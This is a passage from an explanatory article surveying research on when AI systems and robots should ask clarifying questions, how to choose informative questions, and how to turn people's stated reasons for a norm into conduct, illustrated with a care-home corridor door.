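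The other test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that valued certainty for its own sake. With the same limits on message length and Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, REVOIR asked 5.2 questions on average and scored 0.55 out of 1 for correctness, while the other version asked 8.2 and scored 0.53. The difference in correctness is small, but the three extra questions evidently didn't improve the answers.

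### Acting first and being corrected

People often object to what an assistant does, and their objections are informative. Most earlier research on clarifying questions left these objections out by assuming that a conversation ends when the assistant acts. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked an average of 2.4 questions instead of 5.2 and received 1.2 corrections, so it needed less help in total. Its score rose slightly, to 0.57. The version that sought certainty still asked 7.8 questions and also received 1.5 corrections.

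At the summer party, the same reasoning could lead the robot to prop the door open without asking. Suppose a carer is in the corridor and would shut the door at once if it ought to be shut, so a mistake loses 3 points instead of 100. The expected score for propping the door open is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1 points, more than the 5 the robot would get by asking permission. If the corridor is empty, that score is again −23.

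Real people may also correct an assistant less often than simulated users do. Nine volunteers who reviewed some of the conversations would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. In a care home, a carer who says nothing about the open door could be content with it, too busy to object or unaware of it.

### Thinking harder and asking less

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a capable reasoning model makes this comparison without a special procedure. They let OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini decide when to ask, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other models behaved similarly. The researchers think the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to consider whether they had understood the question.

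When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered immediately with some reasoning, it outscored all the methods that could ask, apparently because it listed several interpretations and answered each one. This works for a question about a film, but not for a robot that has to leave a door either open or shut.

These were small models, and larger ones may be better at judging when to ask. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that reasons longer will more often check what people want.

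### When people themselves ask

People seem to decide whether to ask in roughly the way the formula recommends. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. Participants tended to recite the list if it was short, but were more likely to ask if it was long and they couldn't guess whether the customer wanted a cocktail or a soft drink.

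The researchers explain this by expected regret, which is how much worse the best action now is expected to turn out than the best action with full knowledge. It equals the value of a complete and true answer. At the party, the robot that keeps the door shut has an expected regret of 7. In their model, people become steadily more likely to ask as expected regret grows, rather than switching to asking at an exact threshold. The model predicted the rate of clarifying questions well, and versions that ignored either the uncertainty or how bad a wrong action would be did worse.

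In a second experiment, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to open a cabinet, ask which one or do something else. They were much more likely to ask with two cabinets than with one, but a third made no further difference. They were also somewhat more likely to ask, and less likely to act, in other scenes where a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

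Participants rated the reply "Why should I do that?" far less likely than asking which cabinet or simply opening one. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that this reply sounds like a challenge to the person giving the instruction, which carries a social penalty. This gives some support for penalizing the reason question more than the permission question, as in the door example.

This experiment doesn't show that people avoid asking for reasons in general. The question there was useless as well as rude, because knowing why a friend wants a pot doesn't help anyone find it. At the care-home door, the reason determines what the robot should do, and "Why do you shut this door in the evening?" is a milder way to ask.

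### Harm that cannot be undone

The more serious the possible harm, the less doubt is needed to make asking worthwhile. The table applies this to the party example, assuming that a permission question still carries a 2-point penalty and always gets the right answer. For three different losses, it shows what the robot should do as the probability that the resident is the reason rises.

| Loss if she reaches the stairs | Prop open without asking | Ask | Keep shut without asking |
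|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Below 20% | 20% to 80% | Above 80% |
| 100 | Below 2% | 2% to 80% | Above 80% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.2% | 0.2% to 80% | Above 80% |

When the probability is low, the robot would prop the door open without asking, so the answer protects it from the loss. A loss ten times as large therefore justifies asking at a tenth of the probability. The upper limit stays at 80% however bad the accident would be, because above that probability the robot will keep the door shut anyway, and asking could only gain it permission to let in some air.

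Some harms are also irreversible, and a large number in the table doesn't fully capture this. If the resident falls down the stairs, a correction comes too late, so the robot can't ask fewer questions by acting first, as REVOIR did. The formula also needs a common unit for comparing a wasted minute with an irreversible mistake, and Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that there is no obvious one.

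Small risks also add up. With a loss of 100, the robot in the table props the door open without asking when the risk is 1%. If it took an independent 1% risk every evening, it would have less than a 3% chance of getting through a year without an accident.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this kind of problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, a learner can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. It tries to maximize its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one in each round. The researchers prove that in general any learner must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

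The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that a learner could pick it up in an ordinary setting, where mistakes can be corrected. In such cases, there is an algorithm that does almost as well as the mentor while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea, which is to act alone in situations close to ones the learner has already asked about and to ask in unfamiliar ones. The learner gets feedback only from the mentor, because in life people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

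The mentor in this model tells the robot what to do in the present situation, so the robot's question is closer to asking for permission than asking for a reason. The robot still has to judge which other situations are similar enough for the same answer to apply. A hot evening with the resident at home looks much like a hot evening with her away, and a robot that doesn't know the reason for the norm may treat them the same.

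Asking isn't always the cautious choice. If a resident collapses behind a door that the robot has orders to keep shut, the resident may suffer irreversible harm while the robot looks for a carer. Any harm that happens while the robot waits for an answer counts against asking, and in an emergency it can outweigh the value of the answer.

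## Choosing what to ask

Once a robot has decided to ask a carer about the corridor door, it has to choose a question. It could ask her why the staff shut the door, offer her a list of possible reasons, or describe two evenings and ask which she would prefer. Researchers have worked out the mathematics most fully for the last kind, called a preference query, in which the robot shows a person two or more options and asks which is better. Active preference learning is the study of how to choose these queries so that a machine needs as few as possible.

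Comparisons are easier for the teacher than most alternatives. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) note that people struggle to demonstrate some behaviours, such as the motion of an arm with many joints, or to say how many points an action deserves. Most people can still watch two motions and choose the one they prefer.

### Picking the most informative comparison

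The method describes each option by its features, which are measurable properties such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(option) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The robot can measure the features but doesn't know the weights, which represent how much the person cares about each one. It gives every possible set of weights a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule after each answer. For that it needs a model of how people choose between options A and B:

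probability of choosing A = exp(R(A)) ÷ [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

People in this model usually pick the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference is large.

The robot then has to decide which pair to show. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, pick the pair with the greatest mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is the precise form of information gain. It equals

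H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights she might have. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

In the corridor example, we leave out habit and assume the robot assigns equal probability to two reasons for the norm, noise and the resident who wanders. Quiet bedrooms are worth 3 points if the reason is noise and 0 otherwise. Safe stairs are worth 3 points if the reason is the resident and 0 otherwise.

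| The carer chooses between | Robot's uncertainty | Carer's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open with the kitchen closed and nobody by the stairs, or door open with the kitchen busy and a colleague by the stairs | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Shutting the door at 8.00 or at 8.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shutting the door or leaving it open on an ordinary evening | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

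In the kitchen pair, the carer has to choose between quiet and safety. A carer who shuts the door because of noise would choose the quiet evening 95% of the time, and one who is worried about the resident would choose it 5% of the time, so a single answer raises the robot's confidence about her reason from 50% to 95%. Asking about the five-minute difference wouldn't help because she could only guess, and neither would asking about the ordinary evening, when she would shut the door for either reason.

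The formula replaced an earlier one that gave the first two rows the same score. With the earlier formula, Sadigh and colleagues chose the question expected to remove the most "volume", meaning the probability that an answer takes away from the robot's hypotheses before the rest is scaled back up to 100%. With two options, the expected volume removed equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, which is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 for both the kitchen pair and the five-minute difference. The earlier method still learned faster in simulated driving than methods that didn't choose their questions actively.

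Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options always gets the best possible volume score. They argue that the older method worked in practice only because its search tended to get stuck on a more useful question before finding one like this. The method could also produce questions nearly as bad, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

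To compare the two methods, 15 people taught simulated cars and throwing robots, and 12 taught a robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier in every setting, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which combines such questions with demonstrations, again found that information gain needed fewer answers.

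The robot loses little by picking one question at a time instead of planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues' guarantee implies that if it asks about 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible sequence contains, it gets at least 90% of the information that sequence would give. They also prove that the robot should stop when every question's information gain is smaller than the burden of answering it. But this rule counts all information equally, so a robot could keep asking about differences that never affect what it does.

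### From "which?" to "why?"

The carer's choice on an ordinary evening taught the robot nothing, but her reason for it would have. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a follow-up to each comparison that asks which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. Their model of the answer is

probability of naming feature f ∝ exp(β × w_f × difference between the options in f)

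where β sets how reliably people identify the right feature. People are thus most likely to name a feature if they care about it and the options differ in it.

On the ordinary evening, shutting the door improves both quiet and safety. With β set to 1, a carer who shuts it because of noise will name noise 95% of the time, and one who is worried about the resident will name it 5% of the time. Asking "why?" as a follow-up therefore gains 0.72 bits from a pair for which asking "which?" gains nothing. It works on the evening the carer has just had, while "which?" could separate the two reasons only with an unusual pair of evenings.

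Basu and colleagues tested the idea on a driving task with seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, the follow-up helped the car find the right weights faster, even when the simulated people made mistakes.

Ten students then taught a car in both ways, answering 20 questions of each type. The researchers showed them how the two resulting cars would drive in ten test scenes. The students preferred the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. On a seven-point scale, they rated the feature questions an average of 5.8 for usefulness and 6.3 for helping them compare the options. A pilot study had also found that people's comparisons were more consistent when they were also asked a feature question, perhaps because the robot then chose pairs that differed in only a few ways.

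Both cars asked 20 questions, but each of the richer questions had two parts and so took more work to answer. The study therefore doesn't show that asking "why?" is a better use of the same effort, though it does suggest that people didn't mind the extra work.

The car learned better from simulated people who could answer "I don't know" to the feature question than from those who had to guess. In one test, the probability on weights close to the true ones rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. But when the researchers had the car account for these answers in advance while choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23. They hadn't expected this, and suspect that the model of these answers interacts badly with volume removal, the method the car used to choose questions.

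A larger limitation for norms is that the person can only pick from features the robot already has, so a carer couldn't name smoke if it wasn't on the list.

### What people leave unmentioned

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) let people describe what matters in their own words, and the learner draws conclusions from what they leave out. Someone choosing between two wild mushrooms might say that she prefers one for its colour and shape. The learner infers that weight, height, smell and texture didn't affect her choice, so she would have chosen the same way if the two mushrooms had swapped weights. It adds this imaginary comparison to its data, along with every other combination of swaps among the unmentioned features. If all four differ between the mushrooms, one answer yields 15 extra comparisons.

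The learner also asks for a preference on each feature, such as which mushroom has the better colour. It scores the reward function on how well the function predicts both the choices between mushrooms and the feature preferences. Weighting the two equally worked best.

In simulations, the full method needed fewer examples than comparisons alone, and the advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task that used people's real, often untidy descriptions, which GPT-4 turned into lists of relevant features.

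Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, and again the full method learned best. People who compared every feature took longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and found it harder to describe their preferences. People who also gave a description showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time, but with groups of 12, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

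Unlike carers, the participants also always knew exactly why one mushroom was better than another. The researchers gave them the reward functions, for example how many points a colour was worth, and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study shows that people can pass on reasons they already know, which is easier than working out why they follow a norm.

An omission is also weaker evidence in a corridor than in a list of six features. A carer who says "because of the resident" may not have thought of smoke, or may assume that everyone knows about it. Peng and colleagues reduce the risk of reading too much into omissions by swapping only values that appear in the pair the person has just seen. They assume that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant to that choice, but not that it is irrelevant everywhere.

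### Aiming at what the teaching left unclear

Most of the methods so far start without any observations, but a robot in a care home will have watched people for weeks before it asks anything. Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu at MIT have studied how a robot can use what it has seen to decide what to ask.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop. She keeps the mug upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just couldn't attend to everything at once. The paper treats this variation as a warning sign. The robot compares how much each feature varies in her demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where someone is attending to it and in simulations where nobody is. It then names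 the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm in this way. Sometimes the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, sometimes it first showed what it had learned, and sometimes it named the feature it was unsure about. Its reward function improved on average only when it named the feature. People often misjudged which feature the robot had failed to learn when they had only watched it.

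Much of the improvement came from how the robot used the demonstrations. Once it had named a feature, it could assume that people were attending to it and give that part of their behaviour more weight. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations this extra weight, the differences between the three methods were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 participants liked that method best.

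In October 2026 the same researchers published a version that asks for comparisons instead of more demonstrations. As Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, argue, someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature may well struggle again. Their robot sorts the features into three groups and begins with a different belief about each:

| What the robot concludes about a feature | Its starting belief about the weight |
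|---|---|
| It matters, and people handled it consistently | Keep what the demonstrations suggest |
| It matters, but the demonstrations left it unclear | Discard the demonstrations and treat the weight as unknown |
| It is irrelevant to the task | Assume the weight is close to zero |

To find the irrelevant features, the robot asks a language model about each feature ten times and takes the majority answer. It then uses the same information-gain formula as Bıyık and colleagues to choose pairs of motions for the person to compare. Because nearly all its uncertainty is now about the unclear features, the formula selects pairs that differ in them. The robot can also tell the person what it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and ask her to focus on that when she compares the motions. In that case, it assumes that her answer gives no information about the other features.

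In simulation, the robot carried either a cup past a laptop or a sharp utensil past a stove, with one or two features unclear at the start. Across 20 such set-ups, the corrected starting belief led to an average of 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. A version that only gave less weight to the irrelevant features had a smaller gain, so discarding misleading evidence about the unclear features probably produced much of the benefit.

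In these simulations, when only one feature was unclear, telling people to focus on it made the robot's performance rise quickly and then fall. Answers about that feature alone couldn't teach the robot how to balance it against the others.

The researchers then had 12 people teach the robot to carry coffee under all four combinations of the two ideas, with ten comparisons for each of two tasks. The corrected belief and the explanation each improved what the robot learned by a similar amount, and the two together worked best. Only the explanation affected how demanding people found the work:

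| Robot's starting belief | Explanation given | Workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 |
| Corrected | No | 25.1 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 |
| Corrected | Yes | 17.2 |

People also found the questions easier, and understood their purpose better, when the robot explained what it was unsure about. But they didn't feel the questions covered the task any better, and their rankings of the four versions didn't differ significantly. Some felt constrained. One wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features personally. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, though they haven't tested this with people.

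The study tested the questions separately from the diagnosis that guides them. The researchers used demonstrations from a simulated teacher and told the robot which feature was unclear. In practice, a robot that misdiagnoses a well-taught feature as unclear discards good evidence.

The diagnosis would also miss the main difficulty in the corridor. It looks for features that people handle inconsistently, but the staff protect both quiet and safety every evening by shutting the door. The robot would therefore count both as well taught, although it couldn't tell which one the staff cared about. To find that kind of gap, it would have to look for features that always change together. The explanation is easier to apply here. If the robot said, "I can't tell whether this door is for the noise or for somebody's safety", the carer would learn what it was missing, although the wording would also suggest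 two answers to her.

### Letting a language model write the questions

All of these robots needed a list of features in advance, but a language model can write questions without one. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes, telling it each time to ask the question that would reveal the most new information. GPT-4 then read the conversation and estimated how likely the person was to say yes to each of a set of new cases, which the person judged separately.

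The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles people would like to read, which strings of text look like valid email addresses, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The bread task, with 121 participants, is the closest of the three to a norm. Different people got different kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example | One participant's answer |
|---|---|---|
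| Generated case | Is it ethical to steal from a large company that would hardly notice, to feed your family? | Yes to feed the family, but not to get back at the company |
| Yes or no | Is it ethical if you can afford the bread but the shop is closed? | No, because you would damage the shop |
| Open | How do circumstances such as extreme hunger affect the ethics? | Stealing is wrong, but doing it to survive isn't immoral |

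None of these is a "why?" question, yet all three people gave a reason. They could write as much as they liked, and the person with the generated case raised a motive that wasn't in the question, revenge on the company. A robot that asks closed questions should therefore let people add to their answers.

In the bread task, all three kinds of question significantly improved GPT-4's predictions compared with no conversation. But none was significantly better than having people write a paragraph about their views. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that questions had a significant advantage over other methods only in the tasks about articles and email addresses.

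The best kind of question varied across the three subjects. Yes-or-no questions scored higher than written paragraphs in all of them, but open questions did particularly well for articles, and only generated cases significantly improved predictions about email addresses. People generally found yes-or-no questions and generated cases less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph. Those who wrote a paragraph about stealing bread also overestimated how complete it was, rating its coverage 5.4 out of 7 at first but only 4.8 after seeing the test cases.

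GPT-4 had no special training in asking questions, but *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask them. The model questioned simulated people on 25,500 combinations of a person and a task, then trained on the questions that made a good final response more likely. After two rounds, its responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, bring the information-gain formula back in. Calculating it exactly is impractical for open conversation, because there are too many possible goals and answers. During training, however, the researchers know what the simulated user wants, so they can use a simpler score:

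reward for a question = log-probability of the true goal after the answer − log-probability before it

They average this over the words of the goal, so that long goals don't count for more. Deciding not to ask scores zero. The simulated user also has to withhold details unless the question is specific and relevant. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward by asking something vague.

The researchers trained a small model to step in with questions when an agent got stuck on a shop's or airline's customer-service task. The comparison below uses one such agent:

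| Questioner | Tasks completed | Questioner's turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's rating of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

When the model was trained to ask questions that another model rated highly, the agent did worse than with no questions. A question can evidently sound good but tell the agent little of what it needs to know. Training on information gain raised success by an average of 3.7% across five agents and added only 0.3 steps per task. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) extends this work with a counterfactual version of information gain.

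These methods would be hard to apply directly to norms. The reward requires a true goal to score against. A test designer can specify a customer's order, but nobody can specify the true reason behind a care home's rule in the same way. The training also depends on simulated people. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared simulated people with real ones, the simulations were a useful guide for the tasks about articles and email addresses but not for the moral task. A model trained this way may learn to ask good questions about booking flights but bad ones about norms, such as a care home's rule about doors.

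### Open questions, lists and contrasting cases

A robot that wants the reason behind a norm can ask for it in at least three ways:

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Why do you shut this door in the evening? | The answer may be vague or cover only part of the reason |
| Multiple choice | Is it for the noise, for a resident's safety, or something else? | The list may omit the true reason or suggest a false one |
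| Contrasting case | If the kitchen closed for a week, would you still shut it? | It separates only the reasons the robot has thought of |

An open question can reveal a reason the robot has never considered, such as smoke. It can also provide more information at once. If noise, the resident and habit are equally likely reasons, a clear and truthful answer to an open question provides 1.58 bits, while a yes or no about the kitchen provides at most 0.92. If the carer would stop shutting the door, the reason is noise. If she would carry on, the robot needs another question, perhaps about what she would do if the resident moved out. Identifying the reason this way would take 1.67 questions on average, compared with one open question answered well. Real answers are rarely that clear, which reduces the advantage.

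A list of possible reasons saves the carer from composing an explanation and the robot from interpreting one. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a set of instructions for a model to make its questions easy to answer by offering levels, such as brief, moderate or detailed. Reasons don't lie on a scale like that, so someone has to think of the alternatives to list.

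A language model could draft the reasons that people choose from. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a model imagine a large and varied group of people choosing between two items, then list several distinct reasons for each choice, all short and general enough to apply to other choices. The instructions reject "It has better acting" because it judges quality rather than expressing a preference. A list of reasons for shutting a door should likewise leave out "it's good practice". It should also include "no particular reason" and "something else", since otherwise a carer who shuts the door out of habit, or because of smoke, would have to pick a wrong answer.

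The carer can answer questions about contrasting cases without knowing her own reasons, because she only has to judge what should happen on a particular evening, as she does every day at work. A robot can find such cases by looking for situations in which the competing reasons call for different actions, as in the kitchen pair in the earlier table. But she may give the same answer for a reason that isn't on the robot's list. If she would still shut the door when the kitchen is closed, her reason could be the resident or habit, but it could equally be smoke.

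No study has compared how well these three forms of question uncover the reasons behind norms. Their weaknesses suggest asking an open question first, then asking about a contrasting case. Suppose the carer answers the open question with "the noise". The robot can then ask whether she would leave the door open if the kitchen closed for a week. If she says no, noise can't be the whole reason, and the robot learns this before it props open a fire door.

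## Turning an answer into conduct

A carer has told the robot that the staff shut the corridor door because a resident wanders at night. The robot has to store that answer in a form that will change what it does. Researchers have tried several forms, which differ in how widely the robot can apply a reason beyond the original case and in whether the reason ever allows it to break the norm.

### A rule for each reason

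The simplest form is a rule that links a fact to a duty. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns such rules from criticism. In the paper's example, the agent delivers packages across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in.

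The agent starts with no rules, so it ignores a drowning person and carries on with its delivery. A "moral judge" then tells it which duty it broke and which fact gave rise to the duty: it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent stores this as a default rule, which holds unless a more important rule overrides it:

person in the water → rescue them

Another correction might add "person on the bridge → wait". These two rules conflict when someone is drowning and the only way to reach them is across an occupied bridge. Until the agent has a ranking, it picks one at random. If it waits, the judge says it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent already has that rule, so it only adds a priority that puts rescuing above waiting.

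From then on, it decides what to do by a procedure based on the work of the philosopher John Horty:

1. It lists the morally relevant facts in the scene.
2. It finds the rules that these facts trigger.
3. If no single action fits all the resulting duties, it drops any rule that a higher-ranked one overrides.
4. It rules out every action that doesn't fit the remaining duties and chooses among the rest.

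Once the agent has ranked its rules, it treats cases alike when they have the same relevant facts and conflicts, and anyone can look up which rule it followed.

In the corridor, the carer's answer would become "a resident wanders at night → shut the corridor door". When the resident moves out, the rule stops applying and the robot may leave the door open. But the rule doesn't cover the garden gate, because it mentions only one door. Somebody would have to correct the robot again at the gate, or state the duty more broadly, as "keep her away from danger", and teach the robot which actions fulfil it.

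The ranking can also go further than the carer intended. Suppose she tells the robot one evening that it should have opened the door because people were too hot. The robot adds a rule about heat and ranks it above the rule it had been following about the resident. It will now open the door on every hot evening, although she may have corrected it only because a colleague was sitting by the stairs that evening. If another carer later makes the opposite correction, the ranking will become contradictory. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

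This agent never asks for a reason. The judge gives it one only after it has done something wrong, so someone may drown before the agent learns to rescue people. A robot that asked carers why they shut the door could get the same kind of information, a fact and a duty, before anyone was harmed.

### The bridge agent in practice

Dargasz (2025) built and tested the agent in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Separate neural networks, trained by trial and error, handled deliveries, rescues and the risk of pushing someone. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the tests don't show how the agent would cope with people's explanations.

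The thesis compares this agent with one that learned only from rewards for deliveries and rescues, and penalties for pushing people. The table shows results from 1,000 test runs in each setting. The rescue figures cover runs in which someone was in the water.

| Setting | Agent with reasons | Agent with rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Same map as in training | 631 of 631 rescued, 44 pushed | 874 of 874 rescued, none pushed |
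| People fall in at a new place | 99 of 396 rescued, none pushed | 61 of 791 rescued, 7 pushed |
| Someone blocks a different bridge | 438 pushed, 1,000 deliveries | 195 pushed, 477 deliveries |

On the familiar map, the agent with rewards did better. It had learned where a person would fall in and went there to wait, while the agent with reasons often finished its delivery before anyone fell. The agent with rewards had also learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still reach a drowning person in time. The agent with reasons pushed someone in all 44 cases where its duties conflicted, as its ranking required.

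Dargasz argues that the judge didn't know how long people took to drown, and that an agent shouldn't base its moral priorities on a quirk of one simulated map. That defence is fair for this map, but a real rescuer can often see whether a swimmer is struggling, and this agent cannot take that into account.

In another test, the agent started 1,000 times with its duties in conflict, and chance determined whether a collision pushed someone into the water and when a swimmer drowned. With a 10% risk of drowning at each step, the agent saved 761 people and pushed 456 in. When the risk rose to 30%, it saved only 413 but still pushed 450 in. Dargasz accepts that such a large change should arguably affect the agent's priorities, but also points out the opposite danger, that an agent trained on rewards might suddenly change its behaviour when the risk rises from 10% to 11%, a difference with hardly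 any moral significance.

The other two rows of the table show that an agent can have the right reasons and still act badly. When people began falling in at a new place, the agent with reasons identified its duty to rescue them but headed for the old place. Retraining the rescue network alone fixed this, while the agent with rewards had to be retrained completely. When someone blocked a different bridge, the agent with reasons pushed people 438 times without registering a conflict, because its network hadn't learned to detect the danger there. A care-home robot could likewise have the right reason to keep a resident away from the stairs but fail to recognise her when she wears a coat.

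The judge and the agent could also agree on a duty but interpret it differently. The judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge, but the agent had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge also expected the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person, who was sometimes someone it had just pushed in.

### Ranking values

Value-based argumentation, a method from research on AI and law, records which values an action would promote or harm. At the door, one argument might be "Shut it, because that keeps the resident safe", and another "Open it, because people are too hot". The two arguments attack each other, and an attack succeeds unless its target rests on a higher-ranked value. A robot that ranks safety above comfort will therefore shut the door.

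These arguments depend on what an action would achieve now, so a reason can apply to more cases than it does in the bridge agent. If the robot can predict that the resident might get out through the garden gate, it has an argument for shutting the gate too, without being corrected again. If she has moved out, shutting the corridor door no longer makes her safer, so the argument for shutting it no longer holds.

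An AI can also use the method to work out when and how to break a norm. Drivers in Britain keep left so that everyone can make progress safely. When a parked car blocks the lane, a driver can stop, use the other lane or mount the pavement. Stopping prevents progress. If nothing is coming, using the other lane allows progress without endangering anyone, while mounting the pavement might endanger a pedestrian. The values behind the norm therefore support breaking it by using the other lane, but not by mounting the pavement.

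If a car is coming, the decision depends on the ranking. A driver who puts safety first waits, while a reckless one who puts progress first pulls out and hopes the other car will stop. Under the method, each driver's own ranking justifies their choice, so a designer has to supply an acceptable ranking. It could come from court decisions or moral tales, but these can disagree. In Aesop's fable, the ant puts justice above mercy and refuses to feed the grasshopper who played all summer, whereas the father in the parable of the Prodigal Son puts mercy first.

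A simple ranking of values also ignores how much of each is at stake. If safety always comes before comfort, a tiny risk to one resident outweighs a corridor of people suffering in a heatwave. The robot could learn which value matters when the carer shuts the door by asking her why she does it, but to learn how she weighs values against each other, it would have to ask about evenings when they conflict.

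### Interviewing people about what matters

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman asked people what they value and how their values fit together. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, begins with an interview by a chatbot based on GPT-4. Simply asking people for their values often produces slogans. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper that discusses the method, gives "pro-choice" and "pro-life" as examples.

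The chatbot therefore asks what people pay attention to when they make a choice. If someone answers with a rule, it can ask what good the rule is meant to enable, which is very close to asking for a reason. If that doesn't work, it can ask for a story from the person's own life or about someone they admire. It then sets aside anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open, but they value a place where the two of them can talk intimately.

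The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to look for. One interview topic was how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people wanted it to help her make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and others wanted it to help her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective.

To connect the cards, GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" to mean that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else important. If most participants agree, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. It then ranks the values with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used for web pages. A value ranks higher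 when other high-ranking values point to it.

They tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The other topics were a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework and the weapons used in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Half the participants finished within about 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgments of wisdom formed only one small loop. In a follow-up survey, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position.

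Women who had considered an abortion most often described the value "Informed Autonomy". This value rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This suggests that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone having to choose the experts, although it is only one example.

Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change of value would look like a plausible gain, which may have influenced people's judgments of wisdom. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. They report that participants endorsed values from other topics about as often as values from their own topic, 38.3% of the time compared with 38.2%. But the software had already selected values similar to the participant's own, so this is weak evidence that the values generalize. The study didn't train a model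 on the graph, so it can't show whether the interviews would improve a machine's behaviour.

Still, a values card could help a robot know what to look for, which a rule leaves out. In NormAct, models often broke norms because they hadn't noticed that a norm applied. A carer's card might include looking for signs that a resident is lost or frightened, and the robot could do that at the gate as well as in the corridor. The card wouldn't cover whether to shut the gate, so the robot would still need to work that out or ask.

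### Learning from written explanations

A language model can also learn from explanations attached to people's preferences. Developers often train models on pairs of responses with the better one marked. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) added a written rationale to each pair and trained the model to produce the rationale as well as to favour the better response.

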